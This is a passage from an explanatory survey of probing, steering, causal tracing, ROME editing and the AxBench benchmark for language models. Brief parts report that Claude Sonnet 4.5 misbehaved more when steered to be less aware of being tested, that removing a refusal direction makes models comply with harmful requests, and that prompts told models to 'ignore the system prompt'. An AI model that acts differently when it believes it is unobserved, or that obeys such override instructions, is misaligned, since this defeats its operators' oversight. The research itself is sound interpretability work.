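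Steering adds a direction to the hidden state. Adding (2, 1) turns the average state without the concept into the average state with it. A step of the same length in the detector's direction adds about (0.28, 2.22) instead. This barely changes the first number and moves the second more than two standard deviations past the average for states with the concept, so the resulting hidden state is unlike those of either class.

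The effect on the output depends on the later layers. If they respond only to the first number, the mean difference changes it by 2 and the detector by only 0.28. If they respond only to the second, the detector has the larger effect, changing it by 2.22 compared with 1 for the mean difference. The algebra therefore shows that the two directions can differ, but not that the mean difference always steers better. The detector's formula accounts for how hidden states vary but not for how the rest of the network responds to them.

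### Probing and steering compared

Which direction steers better in real models is an empirical question. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied it in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Earlier work had compared a probe with the mean difference, and the AxBench benchmark found that the two can detect equally well but steer differently. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested a whole family of directions between them:

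*w*(*λ*) ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹*Δμ*.

A small *λ* keeps the correction for variance, and a very large one removes it, leaving the mean difference. Here *λ* is expressed in multiples of *τ*, the average within-class variance. In the two-number example, *λ* = *τ* gives a direction about 26 degrees from the mean difference. The added term is also needed in practice, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse.

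Sadeghi and Becker mainly studied truthfulness, using true and false answers to 817 questions, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. They measured detection by AUROC on held-out texts. They measured steering by how much it increased the model's preference for the true answer over the most likely false one, or for positive words over negative ones.

A direction can seem to steer a model well only because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, the researchers measured how much pushing the model along each direction changed its next-word predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that produced the same small change in those predictions.

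In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best close to *λ* = *τ*, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference scored between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was best with *λ* between 10*τ* and 316*τ*, much nearer the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was in 59 of 60 combinations. In the exception, truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, the mean difference didn't make answers more truthful.

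How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at *λ* = *τ* had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the mean difference. The directions at the probe end of the family were roughly 63 to 76 degrees from the mean difference. Within the limit on side effects, the model could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them, which was too little to compensate.

For sentiment, the best detector initially steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. But the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the direction at *λ* = *τ* fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect, and the in-between direction lost its advantage in two of the three models. The separation between detecting and steering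 remained after this change, so it is a more reliable result than the in-between direction's advantage.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another. They fitted a linear map *M* from model A's hidden states to model B's on neutral text, and another map *N* back from B to A. A steering direction *δ* is a displacement, so its counterpart in B is *Mδ*. A probe scores hidden states, so applying A's probe in B means first mapping B's hidden state *h* into A's space. If the probe's weights are *w*, the score is *w·*(*Nh*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)*·h*, so the probe's counterpart in B is *N*ᵀ*w*.

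A way of detecting a concept seems easier to transfer between models than a way of changing it, but the evidence is thin. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance. The comparisons also share three models, so they are far from independent. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

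Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge other limits. Their main analyses used one layer per model, and the truthfulness directions came from the same dataset used to test them. A larger preference for the true answer doesn't always mean the model gives that answer. The neutral sentences can't show whether a push disrupts the task. The researchers also computed their directions with a formula, and a probe trained in the usual way on few examples may find different directions.

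### Directions that change with the prompt

The mean difference has its own weakness because it depends on which texts researchers choose to average. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for it with the mean difference between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and paired each test framing with each ordinary-use framing, making 36 pairs, while keeping the task text identical.

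Two directions computed from different halves of the tasks, using the same pair of framings, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) With different framings, the cosine averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more tasks therefore makes the estimate of a direction more precise, but that direction still depends largely on the chosen wording.

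The choice of framings can reverse a conclusion. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between size and the evaluation-awareness score was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another, though the pairs differed only in how they described ordinary use. Two published studies had disagreed about whether this score rises or falls with size, and both results lie within the range Noël found. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

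The test set added to the problem because its examples of tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its examples of ordinary use were real user requests. As a result, even directions with no information about testing recovered a substantial fraction of the published scores. Noël recommends using many prompts and comparing the results with those from such uninformative directions.

Noël measured only detection, so steering may vary less with the wording. But researchers at Anthropic used a direction from a single pair of prompts to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved more. Repeating the experiment with other wordings would show how much that increase depended on the pair they used.

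### Tracing a fact and editing it

Localisation could allow more direct control than a probe, since it is supposed to find the part of the network that produces a behaviour. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used way to locate facts in a model and a way to rewrite them. Each layer of the models studied in the paper has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each word separately. Both add their output to the hidden state.

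Meng and colleagues locate facts with causal tracing, which copies hidden states from a normal run of the model into a run with garbled input. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model normally predicts "Seattle". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" lowers the probability of that answer. The researcher then restores the saved hidden state at one word and layer, and the resulting rise in probability is the tracing effect there. Repeating this at every word and layer shows which hidden states most affect the answer. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed far more than attention at that position,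 so the researchers proposed that the MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject.

They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the MLP's second weight matrix *W* as a memory that turns a key *k*, which identifies the subject, into a value *v*, which holds what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

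1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the numbers inside the MLP. This gives the key *k*\*.
2. Search for an MLP output *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace *W* with *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C* describes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

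In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one for essentially all of the original prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. After ordinary fine-tuning, which retrains weights on the new fact, that figure was only 40.4%. ROME worked best in about the same middle layers that tracing had picked out, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where and how the model stores facts.

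### Does tracing show where to edit?

That agreement was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and found many of them in layers 1–3 or 16–20. The usual editing methods change layers 4–9, yet they work well for these facts too.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) compares, for each fact, the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, measured as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. If the best place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it, the two should rise together. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

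| Information used to predict an edit's success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME averaged above 96% success at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer probably reflects failures at the last layer. However, tracing was no better at predicting whether edits carried over to paraphrases or left similar subjects unchanged. With other editing methods and goals, the layer explained less, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

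Knowing where a fact is in a model might help with deleting or strengthening it, even if it doesn't help with inserting a false one. Hase and colleagues tried both and found almost no relationship between where tracing located a fact and where editing worked best. They then made the editing problem as similar to tracing as they could, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing helped a little here, explaining about 3% more of the variance in editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

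Hase and colleagues argue that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a fact equally well. On this account, tracing shows where the information passes during a run but doesn't show where an edit will work. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They caution that they tested only short English statements of fact, on models no larger than GPT-J.

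### Later evidence on localisation

Researchers often support a claim about where a concept is located in a model by showing that an edit there works. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests how strong this evidence is. It starts from an earlier method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful. The method uses probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units within its attention layers, and adds a mean difference to each head's output. Editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing random ones, which seemed to show that truthfulness was located there.

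Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, training it on pairs of true and false answers. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as retraining the attention output weights throughout the model, but editing random heads often worked just as well. The chosen heads probably had an advantage originally because the same statistics were used to choose the heads and build the edit. Editing a single head could also be enough. Of 24 heads picked at random, five each matched the full retraining on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

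This weakens the argument that a successful intervention confirms an explanation. If the best edit works equally well in many places, its success in one place is weak evidence that the concept is there. A convincing test must show that equally well-designed edits fail elsewhere. Wang and Veitch studied one concept in one model, so other concepts may be easier to localise.

The 2024 paper *Mechanistic Unlearning* suggests that tracing has the wrong target. It distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer, and proposes editing the lookup, because someone may find another way to extract knowledge that stays in the hidden states. On this view, localisation may still guide editing, but only if researchers know what each component does.

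Other work has found that traces are unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording. Some developers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for instance, edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest combined tracing effect. This may work reasonably well, because averages over many facts are less erratic than single traces, but testing edits at different layers is a more direct way to choose.

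Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did choose their layers that way. Masked diffusion models fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. On average, tracing effects and editing success were again strongest in the same broad region, the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, though the layers didn't match exactly. Even in a good location, edits worked for one-token answers but got much worse as answers grew longer.

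Performance dropped because the researchers had optimised the edit for a completely blank answer, while the model also has to work with half-filled ones. Once Park and Jo included half-filled answers in the optimisation, most of the performance returned. Understanding the model did improve control in this case, but the useful knowledge was about how it produces an answer rather than where it stores the fact.

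Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, comparing localisation methods with each other shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* therefore chooses a location in advance and trains the model to store new information there, so that researchers can compare a method's answer with the known location. This should show whether localisation fails to guide edits because it finds the wrong place or because the right place doesn't matter much.

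### Directions that both read and change a concept

For some concepts, the same direction can be used both to detect the concept and to change the model's behavior. Refusal is the best-known example. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Removing it from the hidden states made the models comply, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The same direction also separates harmful from harmless instructions.

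As Sadeghi and Becker note, the refusal direction is a mean difference, so it fits their results, in which the mean difference usually detected a concept reasonably well, though less well than the best probe. An engineer who starts from the mean difference may get a direction that steers well and is also usable for detection, while starting from the most accurate probe is riskier.

Accurate probes can also steer a model. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They divided each number in the mean difference by its within-class variance, which in the two-number example would give the detector (0.5, 4). They steered each model both ways along each direction and had another language model judge which of two responses was happier, for example. The judge was right 63% to 97% of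 the time, above chance for every model and concept.

These results show that a direction corrected for variance can change behaviour, but not that it is the best choice. Martorell and Bianchi only wanted to check that their probes measured the right thing, so they had no reason to compare this direction with the mean difference or to hold side effects equal. Sadeghi and Becker found another case where the choice of direction matters less. When they steered models toward saying "I don't know", the probe direction had 73% to 100% of the effect of the mean difference on questions where the model was wrong and its answers varied between attempts.

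### When detection is enough

Some tasks only require detection. A bank, for example, might only want to send an application to a human reviewer when its model is likely to be wrong. The most accurate detector is then the right choice, regardless of how well it would steer the model. Whether the model uses the detected information may not matter either, provided the warnings are correct, but it does matter if the reviewer takes a warning as an explanation of the model's decision.

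A detector can also be used to decide when to apply another form of control. Sadeghi and Becker asked their models 4,000 factual questions and steered them along the mean difference toward admitting ignorance. In LLaMA, this turned 44% of the wrong answers that varied between attempts into "I don't know", but also 7% of the correct answers. Steering only when a probe gave a warning reduced the loss of correct answers to about 2% and still replaced 29% of those wrong answers. Weaker steering without the probe replaced 25% for the same loss of correct answers. The probe helped more in Qwen, where the figures were 25% with it and 12% without it.

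The researchers decided beforehand that the probe should preserve at least 80% of the benefit at no more than half the cost, and it met this standard only in Qwen. They also tried a simpler warning signal, the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, which requires output probabilities but not hidden states. That signal met the standard in LLaMA but not in Qwen or Gemma.

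## Steering through internal features compared with prompting

A bank that wants warmer rejection letters from its model could look for a direction for warmth in the model's hidden states and shift them along it. It could also add "write warmly" to the prompt, which takes a minute and needs no access to the weights. When researchers have compared the two approaches, prompting has usually worked better. Since 2025 a few trained steering methods have outperformed it on the best-known benchmark, but they tend to damage the rest of the answer more than prompting does.

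### Editing a readable feature

Bhalla and colleagues fitted several explanation methods into one scheme, so that they could compare them as ways of controlling a model. It has four steps:

1. Encode a hidden state *h* into a list of readable features, *z* = *f*(*h*).
2. Edit the entry for the concept you want, which gives *z*′.
3. Decode the edited list into a new hidden state, *h*′ = *g*(*z*′).
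4. Put *h*′ in place of *h* and let the model continue writing.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) already has an encoder and a decoder. The logit lens is simpler and needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Each readable feature is then a token, such as "yoga". To convert token scores back into a hidden state, Bhalla and colleagues used the matrix's pseudoinverse, the closest substitute when a matrix has no inverse. The tuned lens adds a learned transformation to the logit lens.

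For these three methods, they set the chosen entry to *α* times the largest entry in *z*, so the concept dominates when *α* is above 1. For a probe or a mean difference, they skipped the encoding and added *α* times the direction to *h*. The same *α* can change *h* slightly in one method and greatly in another, so they compared methods by the relative size of the edit, ‖*h*′ − *h*‖ / ‖*h*‖.

Decoding changes the hidden state even when nobody edits anything. The relative error was 0.38 for the SAE on Gemma-2-2B and 1.64 for the one on GPT-2 small. The second error was larger than the hidden state, although the text generally stayed about as coherent. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this problem by adding the lost part, *h* − *g*(*f*(*h*)), back in after the edit.

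### Ten topics and 210 prompts

Bhalla and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B mention one of ten topics: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. Their 210 prompts were open-ended, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", so that almost any topic could fit into a sensible reply.

The intervention success rate is the share of replies that contain the topic word. Another language model rated each reply's coherence, meaning its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The correlation between these ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

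Stronger edits raise the success rate for a while and then ruin the text. Under a strong "yoga" edit, one model named its favourite song as "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" and went on repeating the word. The useful comparison is therefore how often a method succeeds before coherence falls more than a point below the unedited model's average. At that limit, the logit lens and tuned lens succeeded about 50% and 60% of the time, and the other internal methods generally did worse. Simply asking the model to talk about the topic beat all of them. (GPT-2 small had no training in following instructions, so the researchers couldn't prompt it this way.)

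Bhalla and colleagues blame the SAEs' poor results on bad labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes also responded to beans, so strengthening it only sometimes produced mentions of coffee. The probes and mean differences came from 200 pairs of sentences, and every probe classified its test sentences perfectly. The researchers suspect that both methods had picked up accidental regularities in the sentences.

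The logit lens can't mislabel its "yoga" feature, because the feature comes directly from the weights that produce the token "yoga". This also gave it an unusual advantage in the test, which measured success by whether the model produced the word. It couldn't make a model write in French, because no token stands for French. Prompting generally did best again on French, religious speech and gendered language. No internal method worked consistently across models, and one edited model, prompted for a fact about a musical instrument, claimed that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim".

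### AxBench

Ten topics are too few to draw firm conclusions from. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from the labels of published SAE features for those layers. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model itself wrote 72 ordinary responses. The methods that need training data used these 144 examples.

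Wu and colleagues measured detection by calculating the AUROC on about 72 further passages per concept. Some passages were deliberately tricky and used a related word in a different sense. For the concept of a financial bank, for example, such a passage might be about a river bank.

To measure steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They picked the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five. GPT-4o-mini marked each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept (*C*), followed the instruction (*I*) and was fluent (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

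score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*),

or 0 if any of the three marks is 0.

Combining the scores with a harmonic mean, rather than an ordinary average, avoids rewarding a method that forces the concept in and ignores the user. When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The response scored 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, which gives a harmonic mean of 0 and an ordinary average of 1. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. That response scored 2, 2 and 1, for a harmonic mean of 1.5.

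These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.426 | Not tested |

Directions that detect a concept well don't always steer the model well. The probe is an extreme case, since it detects concepts about as well as any method in the table but steers worst. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

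I wouldn't read much into the high detection scores, because a classifier that used only word counts from the passage, and nothing from inside Gemma, scored 0.914. The prompting row also combines two different methods. For detection, GPT-4o-mini read the passage and rated it, so the 0.929 score doesn't mean that Gemma can report its own concepts. For steering, a language model wrote an instruction about the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

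Integrated Gradients did worse than chance. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden states and used Integrated Gradients to score each token. The paper describes combining the token scores by taking the maximum in one place and the average in another. The poor result may be due to the attributions or to how they were combined, and the result alone doesn't show which.

ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, did much better than the other internal methods. It learns a single direction *w* for both detection and steering. The reading at each token is *h·w*, where *h* is the token's hidden state, with negative values set to zero. During training, the method adds *w* to the hidden states, scaled by the average of the strongest readings in the text, and adjusts *w* to make the example responses more likely. The direction therefore depends on both what it detects and how it affects the output.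 At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, close to prompting's 0.698. At layer 20 of the larger model, it scored 0.630, far below prompting's 1.075, mainly because prompting worked much better on that model. Fine-tuning methods, which train the model or small additions to it, averaged between 0.615 and 0.741.

### Choosing better features

AxBench tests an SAE feature together with its label. If the label is wrong, steering will fail even if the feature steers a different concept well. Wu and colleagues accept that automatic labels partly explain the SAEs' poor scores.

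Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. Few features do both. They found an input feature in an early layer of Gemma that responded strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in a later layer made the model write sensible sentences about hair.

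Their test for an output feature takes one run of the model. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," strengthen the feature by a large amount, and check whether the tokens that the logit lens associates with the feature become more likely. A feature that fails this test is a poor choice for steering, however well its label fits the text that activates it.

Keeping only features that passed a strict version of the test gave scores of 0.546 and 0.470 on two layers of Gemma-2-9B, compared with AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But SAEs in their setup scored 0.293 and 0.387 even without filtering, so the filter itself improved the scores by 86% and 21%, and the rest of the gain came from something else in the setup. The higher averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, whereas prompting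 scored 1.075 and 1.072 on the full set.

Jørgensen and Hansen went further and replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each SAE feature to the tag that best fit how often the feature was active in each post. They discarded rare tags and features with weak effects on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On two layers of Gemma-2-9B, SAE steering then came close to the score that AxBench reported for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, and matched it for several forums, but it still scored below prompting.

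Dropping the check on the features' output effects made only a modest difference, so features that matched a human label well usually had the right effect too. This is encouraging for SAEs as explanations. They look less impressive as a control method, because Jørgensen and Hansen used the data to select 50 concepts that suited the SAE, and the concept someone wants to steer toward may not be among them. The simpler tags also raised prompting's score, and the same procedure didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

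The AxBench judge also made mistakes. For example, when a feature labelled "Spain" made the model write its code comments in Spanish, the judge gave the output a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

### Whether prompting is a fair rival

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. SAE features get no comparable training. This is a good objection if the question is whether the SAE has found a real concept in the model. If a feature can steer the model at all, that is evidence for the feature's label, even if a prompt works better.

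The objection is weak if the question is how to control the model. It makes no difference to the bank that its prompt benefits from expensive training that somebody else did. That training has already happened, and ignoring it would only make the internal method look more useful than it is.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from SAE features, which are often very fine-grained, and for not organising those concepts by subject or level of detail. If anything, I would expect concepts from SAE labels to favour SAEs. But scores on many narrow topics may be a poor predictor of whether a method can make a model more honest or less biased.

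Prompting also outperformed single directions in larger models. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains a direction on pairs of responses so that adding it makes the response with the concept more likely than the ordinary one, and removing it does the reverse. On 100 AxBench concepts, a RePS direction scored 1.230 on Gemma-3-12B and 1.269 on Gemma-3-27B, while prompting scored 1.486 and 1.547.

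### Methods that beat prompting on AxBench

By 2026, some steering methods had overtaken prompting on the smaller Gemma-2 models. These are scores for concepts that the methods had trained on, with new instructions, using the layer-20 concept sets:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS, one direction (2025) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
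| HyperSteer (2025) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS (2026) | 1.025 | 1.185 |

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) developed A-PSR by studying how a prompt changes a model's hidden states. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The prompt changed the hidden states a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

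A-PSR therefore lets the strength vary. At each layer, it replaces *h* with

*h* + *α* · max(0, *w·h* + *b*) · *v*,

where *v* is the steering direction, *w* and *b* decide how strongly to push at this token, and *α* is an overall strength that the user sets. The best version learns *v*, *w* and *b* by making the steered hidden states resemble the prompted ones. In a separate test on personality traits, such as sycophancy, Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at equal coherence. A-PSR expressed the traits slightly more than prompting did in two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7) and clearly more in Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6). On AxBench, its gains came from including the concept more often, and on the 2B model its answers were noticeably less relevant.

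Explanation led to better control in this case, although it was an explanation of how prompting works. However, the method didn't consistently match prompting on instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, and for several types of instruction the steered hidden states barely came to resemble the prompted ones.

FLAS, the method introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), has the highest scores in the table. It uses an extra trained network that takes a plain-language description of a concept and moves the hidden state in three small steps, recalculating the direction each time. On concepts it wasn't trained on, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.091. The lead on Gemma-2-9B is small enough to be noise. HyperSteer, which also produces a direction from a written description,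 scored only 0.608 and 0.934 on new concepts.

FLAS shows that changing hidden states can give strong control over a model, but it gives little support to the idea that explanations provide control. The extra network has 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, and nobody can identify the concept by inspecting them. Jin and colleagues found that the paths it takes through the space of hidden states are curved and differ from token to token, so representing each concept as one direction may be too simple. Using the method is a lot like prompting, because someone types what they want and an opaque network carries it out.

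Comparing scores from different papers also takes some care. AxBench reported 0.641 for LoRA on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a version of LoRA on the same model, and 0.867 for a smaller trained addition called a shift adapter. A method's AxBench score can also improve while the method gets worse in other ways. Training the shift adapter with a higher learning rate raised its steering score from 0.851 to 0.867, but its responses overlapped less with the reference answers and it detected the concept less well. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses the same three marks for a different task, steering answers toward six levels of learning such as "understand" and "create", so its score of 1.399 for "evaluate" can't be compared with the scores in the table.

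### Side effects

AxBench measures damage only by fluency and by whether the response follows the instruction. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B using many more tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). They averaged 11 measures of side effects and plotted the average against how clearly the responses expressed the concept.

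On both models, every internal method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage overall. In results for 50 concepts on the smaller model, again marked from 0 to 2, prompting raised the concept mark by 0.96 and lowered the answer's relevance by 0.11. A-PSR raised the concept mark by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48, and FLAS raised the concept mark by 1.06 but lowered relevance by 0.67. Steering with the mean difference raised the concept mark by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27.

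Some loss of relevance is probably unavoidable, because many AxBench concepts have nothing to do with the instruction. A reply about tax deadlines that also has to mention apple trees will go slightly off topic. But prompting lost much less relevance on the same instructions.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the test with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They measured how much of each method's improvement in the combined AxBench score remained after the change of language. Prompting retained all of it, A-PSR 92%, the mean difference 46% and FLAS 43%. For most methods, the answers still expressed the concept but became less relevant and less fluent.

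The average weights every side effect equally, but an engineer who cares only about mathematics would weigh them differently. Some internal methods did beat prompting on individual measures. Both models date from 2024, but I doubt that larger and newer models would help the internal methods catch up, because prompting improved so much with model size on AxBench.

### What a prompt can't do

One advantage of internal steering is that engineers can adjust its strength numerically. They can turn a concept up by a tenth, whereas the effect of changing a prompt from "be warm" to "be quite warm" is hard to predict. Yang and colleagues consider this numerical control the main remaining reason to use internal steering. An automatic system can also adjust the strength while the model runs, for instance by steering only when a probe detects a likely mistake.

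Internal steering is also harder for a user to override. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 simple rules, such as including a telephone number in the response. They tried to suppress each behaviour either with a prompt or by pushing backwards along a RePS direction. In both cases, the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the service). They scored the results as AxBench does, but with the concept mark reversed.

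| Suppression under attack | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Prompt after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| RePS direction | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompts failed more often on the larger model, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also follows the attacker's instructions better. Steering has an advantage under attack because a user can write instructions that counter a prompt but cannot remove a vector from the hidden states by typing. Without an attack, however, prompting suppressed concepts better, scoring 1.258 to steering's 1.031 on the 27B model. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested an attack that filled the prompt with examples of the forbidden behaviour, and found that steering did only about as well against it as a prompt placed after the user's message.

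Engineers can combine steering with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte gave models a formatting instruction and steered them toward it at the same time. With their single-layer steering method, Gemma-2-9B followed 93.1% of the instructions, up from 85.7% with the prompt alone, and its coherence barely changed. Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

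### Steering in production models

The best-known example of feature steering is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic briefly released to the public in 2024. Engineers had strengthened an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this demonstration did not systematically compare steering with other methods. Researchers at Anthropic then tried steering features to reduce social bias. Yang and colleagues cite that work as evidence that concepts are entangled, so steering one can unintentionally change another.

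Steering has been more convincing as a tool for testing models. For example, Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested. A prompt is badly suited to this, because telling the model that nobody is testing it would strongly hint at a test. Steering's side effects can still distort the result, but they do no lasting harm because the developer can discard the steered model afterwards.

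Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research. Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian fit this view, because an engineer who has found the faulty training examples can correct them without steering the finished model.

### Letting users see and change a model's estimates

Ordinary users could also benefit from seeing inside a model. That was the aim of *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen and others, the project from which Bhalla and colleagues took the code for their probes. Chen's team read an open chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its hidden states. They built a panel beside the chat window that showed these estimates in real time and let the user change them to steer the chatbot's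 later answers.

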